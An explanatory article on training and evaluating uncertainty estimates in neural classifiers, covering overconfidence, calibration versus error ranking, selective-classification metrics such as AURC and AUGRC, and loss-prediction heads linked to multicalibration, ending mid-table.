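# Training neural classifiers to produce uncertainty estimates that track their own errors

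## What a classifier's confidence is and why it misleads

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the disease shown in a retinal scan or the topic of a news article. With each answer it gives a number between 0 and 1, its confidence, which users commonly read as the chance that the answer is right. A hospital could use that number to send doubtful scans to a physician and let the rest through. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a wrong answer with high confidence would skip this review. Standard training often produces such confident errors. One line of research tries to prevent them by changing the training so that confidence is lower where the network errs.

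### From an image to a confidence

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox. The network turns the pixels of a photograph into one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. Suppose the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

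The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier answers "cat". The probability it gives that answer, 0.665, is the softmax score, and most systems use it as the confidence.

The usual alternative is predictive entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. With natural logarithms it is 0.83 here; it would be 0 if one class had all the probability and 1.10 if the three classes shared it equally. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same softmax score as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for retinal disease screening, includes both one minus the softmax score and entropy as measures of uncertainty.

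Training needs a third quantity, the loss, which compares the probabilities with the correct label. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. If it shows a dog, the loss is 1.41. The training algorithm changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the training examples.

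### Why training inflates the confidence

In theory, training with cross-entropy should give trustworthy probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the photographs that look like a given one show cats, 20% show dogs and 10% show foxes. A network that outputs exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.80 on them. Outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an average loss of 1.40, and equal outputs give 1.10. Cross-entropy is called a proper loss because no outputs give a lower average loss than the true frequencies. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines a loss as proper if predicting the true distribution *q* never gives a higher expected loss than predicting some other distribution *p*, and strictly proper if every other *p* gives a higher expected loss. For cross-entropy, the extra expected loss from predicting *p* is Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k), the Kullback–Leibler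 divergence, which is zero only when *p* = *q*.

The guarantee holds at the minimum of the loss and, as Minderer and colleagues note, in the limit of infinite data. A real training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label. The loss on that photograph is lowest when the network gives the label a probability of 1, however ambiguous the picture is, and a large network can come close to that on every training example.

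Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, traced how this happens. They split the vector of logits into a direction and a length. Stretching the vector never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted class stays put, but the softmax score rises. In the example:

| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Softmax score | Loss if cat | Loss if dog | Predictive entropy |
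|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.83 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.44 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.04 |

Scaling up the logits lowers the loss on examples that the network already classifies correctly and raises it sharply on the others. Early in training, the misclassified examples limit how large the logits get. Once the network classifies nearly all training examples correctly, almost nothing limits them, and the loss keeps falling towards zero as the logits grow indefinitely. Wei and colleagues measured the average length of the logit vectors while training a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that it kept rising.

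On new images, the network still makes mistakes, and it now makes them with long logit vectors. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) tracked a network through 350 training passes over CIFAR-10. After pass 150, the average loss on the test images began to rise. Misclassified images accounted for all of the increase, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. Predictive entropy fell in both groups, which means the network was growing steadily more confident even in its wrong answers.

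Stopping training earlier is a poor remedy because the late phase also improves the network's answers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the test error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss got worse. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the stopping point where confidence best matched accuracy on validation data, the network trained with cross-entropy had a much higher test error.

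Simple models can be overconfident too. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model and there are many more examples than parameters. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so more data shrinks it. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and training without regularisation (penalties on large weights). The paper also constructs a case in which the fitted classifier is underconfident over part of its range.

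### How general the problem is

Overconfidence became a central topic with the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. They compared a five-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer network. The smaller network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Across their image and text data sets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was typically 4 to 10 percentage points. They found that greater depth, greater width, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and weaker penalties on large weights were all associated with a wider gap, but did not claim that these factors caused it.

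That finding describes the networks of its time. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models in 2021 and found that several newer families, including the Vision Transformer, were accurate and had confidence that closely matched their accuracy. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 9.4 points between confidence and accuracy. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time, with a gap of 3.8 points. The study does not establish why the newer models were underconfident, because architecture, large-scale pretraining and heavy data augmentation changed together. The pattern did not hold on four medical image sets.

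Overconfidence is still a problem. Berta and colleagues observe that models pretrained in a single pass over large data are often well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right, but that miscalibration persists wherever training repeats the same examples many times. This includes fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the loss alone can leave a network underconfident, or overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. A method that only lowers confidence will therefore help some networks and harm others.

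### Ambiguous inputs and unlearned ones

A classifier can make an error because the input is ambiguous. A blurred photograph may fit a cat and a fox equally well, and more training data would not resolve which one it shows. This is aleatoric uncertainty. A classifier can also misclassify a clear photograph because its training set contained nothing similar. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would help.

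Softmax probabilities can express uncertainty between classes, by splitting between cat and fox, but they have no separate way to express that an input is unlike the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrate this with an idealised two-class problem in which an input far from all the training data gets a probability of 1 because the fitted function keeps increasing in that direction. Real networks do the same. Wei and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 network giving a softmax score of 1.0 to a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its ten classes.

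The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their names suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that it depends on the model and the features it receives. Two bird species that differ only in colour remain ambiguous to a network that sees grey images, however long it trains, but a network that sees colour can learn to tell them apart. Covering both kinds matters more for catching errors than labelling them correctly, because a confidence score that responds only to ambiguity will miss mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

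### Three baselines

Experiments on new training methods usually compare them with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, all of which keep the ordinary loss. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that implements all three.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose, undoes the stretching of the logits after training. It divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2, 0 become 2, 1, 0 again and the softmax score drops from 0.867 to 0.665; an underconfident network needs a T below 1. The user picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out validation data. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling cut the average gap from 16.5 points to 1.3 on the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network and,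 in the study by Hekler and colleagues, from 9.4 to 1.6 on ConvNeXt. But a T fitted on ordinary images can widen the gap on degraded ones, as it did for EVA on heavily corrupted photographs. And since T is the same for every image, it lowers confidence in right answers along with wrong ones. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *CLUE*, add that such corrections change only the final output, not the network's internal representations.

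Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each step to discourage overfitting, and practitioners normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The same image then passes through the network many times with different units missing, and the average of the softmax outputs is the prediction. They justify this with a Bayesian derivation in which dropping units at random approximates sampling from the range of networks that are plausible given the data. The method needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout, but it multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. *Beyond Accuracy* uses 50 passes per image.

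Deep ensembles get their variety from separate networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends averaging the probabilities of five networks, each with its own random starting weights and random order of examples. All five are trained on the whole training set; giving each a different random sample made results worse. In the paper's experiments, the ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout, and Gillis and Trappenberg still called them the gold standard in 2026. An ensemble of five takes five times the computation of a single network, both to train and to make each prediction. Some studies use the same name for methods that need less computation. The "deep ensembles" in *Beyond Accuracy* are five final layers on top of one shared, frozen network, so a result for them is weak evidence about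 five full networks.

With several predictions for one image, we can also roughly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If two networks each give cat and dog a probability of 0.5, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and so does each network's own prediction. If instead one network gives cat 0.99 and the other gives dog 0.99, the average is still 0.5 each, with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.06. The difference of about 0.63 comes entirely from the networks' disagreement. Researchers call this difference mutual information and interpret it as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

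### Ways to change the training

Methods that alter training fall into four broad groups. Some add an output, either a confidence head that estimates whether the prediction is right or an extra class that stands for abstaining. Others add a loss term that depends on whether the network classified the example correctly. *Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2024), for example, rewards high predictive entropy on mistakes and low entropy on correct answers. Focal loss and label smoothing soften the loss for all examples, so the network is pushed less strongly towards a probability of 1. Evidential networks replace probabilities with amounts of evidence for each class, so a low total can indicate an unfamiliar input. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues emphasise a difference in schedule that cuts across these groups. Some methods use one loss throughout, while others train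 with cross-entropy first and introduce the new objective in a second phase.

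## Calibration, ranking and selective accuracy: what it means to track errors

A hospital that sends doubtful scans to a physician needs the classifier's confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. A physician who reads that confidence as a probability needs answers given with 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time. A classifier can meet one of these requirements perfectly and fail the other.

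Suppose two classifiers each make ten predictions and get seven right. Classifier A gives a confidence of 0.7 every time. Classifier B gives 0.99 on its seven right answers and 0.95 on its three wrong ones. A's confidence matches its accuracy, but it can't be used to find the mistakes because it is the same for right and wrong answers. B is badly overconfident, yet checking every answer with confidence below 0.97 would catch all three mistakes.

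### Calibration and ranking

Calibration concerns the numerical value of the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value t, a share t of the predictions with confidence t is right. Few predictions in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

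Here n is the number of predictions and n_b is the number in bin b. The 16.5-point gap that Guo and colleagues measured on their 110-layer network is an ECE.

With ten bins of equal width, A's predictions all fall into one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.7, so its ECE is 0. B's predictions all fall into the top bin, where average confidence is 0.978 and accuracy is 0.7, so its ECE is 0.278. The choice of bins changes the result slightly. Bins 0.01 wide would separate B's right answers from its wrong ones and raise the ECE to 0.292, because slight underconfidence in the right answers would no longer offset part of the overconfidence in the wrong ones.

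Ranking concerns only the order of the predictions by confidence. The usual measure is the AUROC for errors, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. B's 7 right and 3 wrong answers form 21 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all of them, so B's AUROC is 1. A's 21 pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a random order. If B's two confidence values were 0.02 and 0.01 instead, its AUROC would still be 1.

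B is easier to fix than A. A rule that turns 0.99 into 1 and 0.95 into 0 would give B perfect calibration and keep its perfect ranking. No rule applied to A's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives both the same confidence. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) make the same point in *Calibrated Selective Classification* about a model that always predicts the average outcome, which has zero calibration error but may be of little use.

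The Brier score mixes the two properties. Applied to confidence, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the sum of a squared calibration error and a remainder, which is the variation in outcomes among predictions with the same confidence. A's score of 0.21 is all remainder, while B's score of 0.271 is all calibration error. Lower is better, so A has the better score, even though only B's confidence could help the hospital find mistakes.

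Calibration still matters in its own right. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably correct, and a system built only to be right could give it without reporting the risk, but a physician who knew the risk might choose different care. Fisch and colleagues therefore train a second network to withhold predictions whose confidence is unreliable, whether or not the predictions are likely to be wrong. Averaged over different withholding rates, this lowered calibration error by 18–25% compared with standard selection rules such as withholding the least confident predictions.

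### The risk-coverage curve

Selective classification uses the confidence ranking. The system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold from the highest confidence to the lowest traces the risk-coverage curve.

B's selective risk is zero up to 70% coverage. The eighth answer is wrong, so the risk rises to 1 in 8, or 12.5%, at 80% coverage. It is 22.2% at 90% coverage and 30% at full coverage. A's confidences are all equal, so they can't be used to choose which answers to keep, and its expected risk is 30% at every coverage.

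A hospital with a fixed threshold needs only one point on this curve. Researchers comparing methods for many possible uses want a single number for the whole curve, and most report the area under it (AURC). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the AURC as the average selective risk over evenly spaced coverages, which is the expected risk if someone picks the coverage at random. The AURC is 0.30 for A and 0.065 for B, and lower is better.

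AURC is lower when the order is better and when the classifier is more accurate. Even B's AURC is above zero, because full coverage includes its three mistakes. Excess AURC is meant to isolate the effect of the order. It subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the same accuracy, here 0.065, which leaves 0 for B and 0.235 for A.

The subtraction does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. On a large test set, ranking predictions at random gives an excess AURC of −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. This is 0.25 for a classifier that is right 70% of the time and 0.095 for one that is right 90% of the time, although both rankings are equally uninformative. It is therefore safe to use excess AURC to compare two scores on the same classifier, but not to compare classifiers of different accuracy.

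Selective classification and calibration are distinct goals, but Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) derive a link between them in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*. They find that training a network to minimise a regularised form of AURC also improves its calibration.

### The weight of one confident mistake

AURC depends heavily on the few most confident predictions. If only the most confident prediction is wrong, the selective risk is 100% at the lowest coverage, 50% at the next, and keeps falling as coverage increases. With ten predictions, moving a mistake from first to second place in the confidence ranking lowers the AURC by 0.1, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by 0.011.

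Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace this to the denominator. Selective risk divides the mistakes by the number of answers given, which is the right figure for a patient whose scan the system has already accepted. For judging the system as a whole, they prefer a generalised risk, which divides the mistakes among the answers by the number of all inputs. It is the chance that a new input will produce an undetected error. The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage is the AUGRC, and it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

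AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

The formula gives 0.15 for A and 0.045 for B. AUGRC always falls when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. With ten predictions, moving a mistake down one place in the ranking lowers AUGRC by 0.01, whatever the mistake's starting position.

The two measures can disagree, as these three orderings of ten predictions show:

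| Places of the mistakes, from most confident | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

The top two rows have the same accuracy and AUROC, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The bottom row has worse accuracy and AUROC than the top row but a better AURC.

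Traub and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-10, one trained with an option to abstain and one that used predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. The abstaining network was more accurate and its confidence ranked its predictions better, but it had the worse AURC because a handful of its 446 errors were very confident. The images behind such mistakes were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure labelling problems in the test set. Among 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

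Weighting confident mistakes heavily suits some uses. For example, an operator who plans to answer only the tenth of inputs with the highest confidence has good reason to care about errors in that group. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the AUGRC over only the relevant part of the curve.

### Uncertainty accuracy and correlation with residuals

Several papers that propose new training methods use another set of measures. They fix a threshold on uncertainty and sort the predictions into a two-by-two table, the uncertainty confusion matrix:

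| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | true certainty (TC) | false uncertainty (FU) |
| Wrong | false certainty (FC) | true uncertainty (TU) |

Uncertainty accuracy is the share of predictions in the two desirable cells, (TC + TU) / (TC + TU + FC + FU). With the threshold at a confidence of 0.97, B scores 1. A has only one confidence value, so any threshold gives all its answers the same label. If that label is "certain", A scores 0.7.

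That 0.7 is A's accuracy, which shows a weakness of the measure. A classifier that is right 95% of the time can get an uncertainty accuracy of 0.95 without flagging any mistakes. A method can therefore raise its score by making fewer errors, and small differences in score between accurate classifiers are weak evidence about the quality of their confidence estimates. The score also depends on the threshold, which Mendes and colleagues tuned on validation data (10% of the dataset) in their experiments on Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training. They also reported a related area under the curve.

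Correlating uncertainty with residuals avoids the threshold. A residual is how far the prediction was from the label on one example, and the correlation is high if uncertainty tends to be large where the residual is large. Unlike AUROC, a linear correlation depends on the values as well as their order, so stretching part of the uncertainty scale can change it.

Mendes and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance between the uncertainties of right and wrong predictions, which is the average distance one set of values would have to move to match the other. If uncertainty is one minus the confidence, B's values are 0.01 and 0.05, so its distance is only 0.04. The distance grows with the gap between the two sets, but a threshold can separate them even when the gap is small, as long as mistakes consistently have higher uncertainty. A training method that pushes the uncertainty of mistakes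 towards the maximum can therefore increase the distance greatly without catching any more mistakes.

Mendes and colleagues saved a version of their network after each training pass and, for each measure, kept the version that did best on that measure in validation. Their results on different measures may therefore come from different stages of training.

### Comparing methods that also change the classifier

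A post-hoc method doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so two post-hoc scores for the same classifier are tested on the same set of right and wrong predictions. New losses and extra outputs can change the predictions. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that each method then creates its own test set, because it has to detect the errors of its own classifier.

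AUROC can rise even when a training method makes the classifier worse. Suppose a network makes 10 mistakes in 100 predictions, with an AUROC of 0.80. A new training method turns 10 right answers into wrong ones and gives these new mistakes the lowest confidences. If the old mistakes still rank below 80% of the right answers, the AUROC rises to 0.90, although the network makes twice as many mistakes and detects the old ones no better. AUGRC, for which lower is better, correctly worsens from 0.023 to 0.036.

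Reporting accuracy next to AUROC reveals the problem, but Jaeger and colleagues note that it does not show how to weigh the two. They recommended AURC because it combines both in one number. Some of them later worked on the paper that proposed replacing AURC with AUGRC.

A combined measure has the opposite weakness, because it can improve when only accuracy has improved. If a method raises accuracy from 90% to 95% and leaves the confidences in random order, AURC falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The user benefits, but the confidence is no better at finding errors. To show that a new loss improves the confidence, a paper has to report accuracy and AUROC as well as a combined measure.

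### How far a classifier falls short of a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why real classifiers fall short of B's ideal order. Their benchmark is the perfect-ordering bound, the accuracy that a classifier would have at each coverage if all its right answers came before all its wrong ones. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the bound at coverage c is

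1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a.

With a = 0.7, the bound is 100% up to a coverage of 70%, 87.5% at a coverage of 80%, and 70% at full coverage. B matches the bound at every coverage. The selective-classification gap is the bound minus the classifier's accuracy at a given coverage. A's gap is 30 points at every coverage up to 70% and then shrinks to zero at full coverage. The area under the gap across all coverages is the excess AURC.

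Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | How often even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the accepted inputs, because they are ambiguous | Cleaner or repeated labels, in part |
| Approximation error | How far the network falls short of that best classifier on the accepted inputs | Larger or pretrained networks |
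| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | Scores that reorder the predictions |
| Statistical error | Chance variation from a test set of n examples, which shrinks as 1/√n | More evaluation data |
| Residual error | Imperfect optimisation, and differences between training and test data | Better optimisation, adaptation to the new data |

Let η_h(x) be the true chance that the classifier's answer on input x is right. An ideal selector with coverage c accepts the fraction c of inputs with the highest η_h. The ranking error is the average of η_h over those inputs minus its average over the inputs selected by confidence score at the same coverage. It is zero if the two sets are the same.

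The five terms set an upper limit on the gap but do not divide it into shares, and they overlap. Bayes noise is averaged over the accepted inputs, so a poor ranking that accepts many ambiguous inputs raises both Bayes noise and the ranking error. The paper's two-class formula for approximation error is also flawed, because it gives zero whenever the classifier predicts class 1, even if that prediction is wrong. The experiments do not depend on the formula, because they vary one condition at a time and measure the whole gap.

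In those experiments, networks with more capacity had smaller gaps, and accuracy at a given coverage was lower on images that human labellers disagreed about more. The same pattern appeared when Gemma 3, a Google language model, answered multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap area of the 4-billion-parameter version was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest.

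The evidence on capacity is weaker than it looks, because the larger model made fewer mistakes but its confidence was no better at singling them out. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gap area fell from 0.114 for the 4-billion-parameter version to 0.091 for the 12-billion-parameter one, while accuracy rose from 56.2% to 68.9%. A random order would give a gap area of 0.324 at the lower accuracy and 0.257 at the higher, so both models have about 35% of the gap that a random order would leave. On MMLU, the figures are 35% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger.

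### Why recalibration rarely changes the order

Applying a strictly increasing function to the confidence scores can reduce ECE to zero, but it doesn't change the ranking of predictions. At any given coverage, the system accepts the same inputs and makes the same errors, so the AUROC, the risk-coverage curve and the gap stay the same.

Functions with flat stretches can worsen the ranking. Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the same value, which erases the order within the bin. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for selective classification, and also against vector and Dirichlet scaling, which adjust the logits of each class separately. These two scaling methods can reorder predictions, but earlier work found that they lowered the AUROC.

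Temperature scaling is a special case because it acts on the logits rather than on the confidence. If z* is the largest logit, the softmax score at temperature T is

1 / (1 + Σ_j exp((z_j − z*) / T)),

where the sum runs over the other classes. With two classes the sum has one term, and a higher T lowers every confidence without changing the order. With three or more classes, the result depends on how all the other logits are spread. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

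| Logits | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

For the input in the bottom row, one competing class scores very close to the top class and the other scores far below it. Raising T hardly changes the close class's probability relative to the top class's, whereas in the top row both competing classes gain considerably, so the two inputs switch order when ranked by confidence.

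Such swaps happen whenever the fitted temperature lies beyond a pair's crossing point, not only when it hits that point exactly, so the paper's claim that they need finely tuned logits is too strong. Temperature scaling has improved AUROC slightly in earlier studies, but its effect on the gap was negligible in Rabanser and Papernot's measurements.

### Gaps measured on CIFAR-100 and under distribution shift

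The main experiment compared four confidence scores on three networks trained on CIFAR-100: a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-50. The scores were the plain softmax score, the same score after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which adds an abstain class and softens labels during training), and an ensemble of five networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that contains the same experiment, gives these averages over five runs:

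| Network and measure | Softmax score | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, gap area | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| Small network, ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18, gap area | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18, ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50, gap area | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
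| WideResNet-50, ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

The contrast is clearest on the small network, where temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but left the gap unchanged. The ensemble had a higher ECE than the temperature-scaled network but cut the gap by about a quarter. On the two larger networks, the ensemble reduced the gap by 21% and 16%. Self-adaptive training reduced it by 6% to 15%, with far less computation than five networks require.

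The softmax score and temperature scaling can be compared directly, since both use the same network and the same answers. The columns for ensembles and self-adaptive training are harder to interpret because these methods can also change accuracy, and the gap area shrinks as accuracy rises even if the ordering doesn't improve. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that training methods affect accuracy and ordering at once. They attribute the smaller gaps to better ordering, but the gap figures alone don't distinguish better ordering from higher accuracy.

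The gap also widened when the test data differed from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, and on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. At a given coverage, accuracy fell further below the bound as the corruption of the CIFAR-10 images increased. Such shifts usually lower overall accuracy too, which by itself tends to enlarge the gap area. Whatever the cause, a threshold chosen on familiar data can let through many more confident mistakes on unfamiliar data.

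## Can a second output know more than the classifier's own probabilities?

Rescaling a classifier's confidence rarely changes how its predictions rank by confidence. Some researchers therefore add a second output, or head, and train it to estimate the classifier's loss on an input whose label is unknown, a task called loss prediction. The head usually uses the same input or internal features as the classifier, so it is unclear what it could learn from them that the classifier did not.

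*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for problems with two classes, a head can improve on the classifier's own estimate of its loss only if the classifier's probabilities are systematically off on some group of inputs that the head can recognise. Anyone with such a head can use it to correct the probabilities.

### The estimate a classifier already gives

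If a classifier outputs p, the probability that the label y is 1 rather than 0, then p already implies an expected loss. If p were the true chance of class 1, the squared loss (y − p)² would be (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages to p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues call this expected loss the self-entropy, H(p). At p = 0.7 it is 0.21. For cross-entropy, the same calculation gives the predictive entropy. Every proper loss has its own H, and computing it takes no extra training.

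A head is useful for predicting the loss only if it predicts the loss better than H(p) does. Gollakota and colleagues measure this by the head's advantage, which is the mean squared error of H(p) as a prediction of the actual loss, minus the head's mean squared error.

The last step is an identity that holds for every proper loss:

loss = H(p) + (y − p) · H′(p)

H′ is the slope of H. For the squared loss, it is 1 − 2p, or −0.4 at p = 0.7. If the label is 1, the identity gives 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.09, which is (1 − 0.7)². If the label is 0, it gives 0.21 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49, which is 0.7².

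The second term contains everything the self-entropy misses. It equals the error of the probability, y − p, multiplied by a known number. A head can therefore predict the loss better than H(p) does only if it can predict part of y − p, which would mean that p was not the best probability available.

### Two groups behind one probability

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.7 for two groups of equal size. The label is 1 for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. These average to 70%, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

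| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| True rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Self-entropy | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Actual average loss | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The self-entropy is right on average but wrong for each group. A head that can tell the groups apart can learn to output 0.13 and 0.29. Rearranging the identity then gives the corrected probability:

p + (predicted loss − H(p)) / H′(p)

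This gives a probability of 0.7 + (−0.08) / (−0.4) = 0.9 for the first group and 0.7 + 0.08 / (−0.4) = 0.5 for the second. Using these probabilities lowers the average squared loss from 0.21 to 0.17.

The head also improves the ranking. The classifier predicts class 1 for everyone with the same confidence, so its AUROC for errors is 0.5. The head ranks the first group's predictions as more reliable than the second's, which raises the AUROC to 0.74. The corrected probabilities put the groups in the same order, so they reach 0.74 as well, without a second output.

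### Multicalibration

In the example, calibration holds overall but fails within groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced a stricter requirement, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent this. Their concern was fairness. A lender could predict a poor community's average repayment rate for every member, which would be calibrated for the community, but the members who are likely to repay would be denied loans.

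A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated, within a small tolerance, on every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, but a limited computation, such as a small decision tree, must be able to recognise each one from the data. Calibration on every conceivable group would require perfect predictions.

Gollakota and colleagues use weights instead of groups. A weight function c gives each input a number between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest value of

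| E[(y − p) · c] |

over a chosen collection of weight functions. They prove that loss prediction and multicalibration are linked in both directions:

- If a head has an advantage of α, multiplying H′(p) by the difference between the head's output and H(p) gives a weight function that exposes a violation of at least α/2.
- If a weight function of the form δ · H′(p), with δ between −1 and 1, exposes a violation of β, then H(p) + βδ predicts the loss with an advantage of at least β².

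If δ is −1 for the first group in the example and 1 for the second, the violation is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and H(p) + βδ gives exactly 0.13 and 0.29. The advantage is 0.08² = 0.0064. Probabilities that are 20 points off can therefore produce an advantage that looks negligible.

A head that does no better than the classifier's own probabilities is weaker evidence than one that does better, because the probabilities may be good or the head may have failed to find the groups on which they are off. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that achieving multicalibration is, in general, as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that correlates with noisy labels.

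### The blind spot at one half

At p = 0.5, the slope 1 − 2p is zero, so the second term of the identity is also zero, and the squared loss is 0.25 for either label. If a classifier outputs 0.5 for a group of inputs and 90% of them belong to class 1, its probabilities are badly wrong, but no head can predict its loss better than the self-entropy does. The same is true of cross-entropy at p = 0.5.

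Near the blind spot, corrections also magnify errors in the predicted loss. At p = 0.55 the slope is −0.1, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss becomes an error of 0.1 in the corrected probability. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several proper losses with different blind spots.

A head that predicts whether the answer is right, instead of predicting the squared loss, avoids the problem. When a two-class classifier answers "class 1", the chance that it is right is the true chance of class 1. That is what p was meant to estimate, so the head gives a second estimate of the same number.

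### What the head can see

How much a head can find depends on its inputs. Gollakota and colleagues arrange the possibilities in a hierarchy, and each level corresponds to a form of calibration:

| The head sees | Example | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Only p | A recalibration curve | Ordinary miscalibration |
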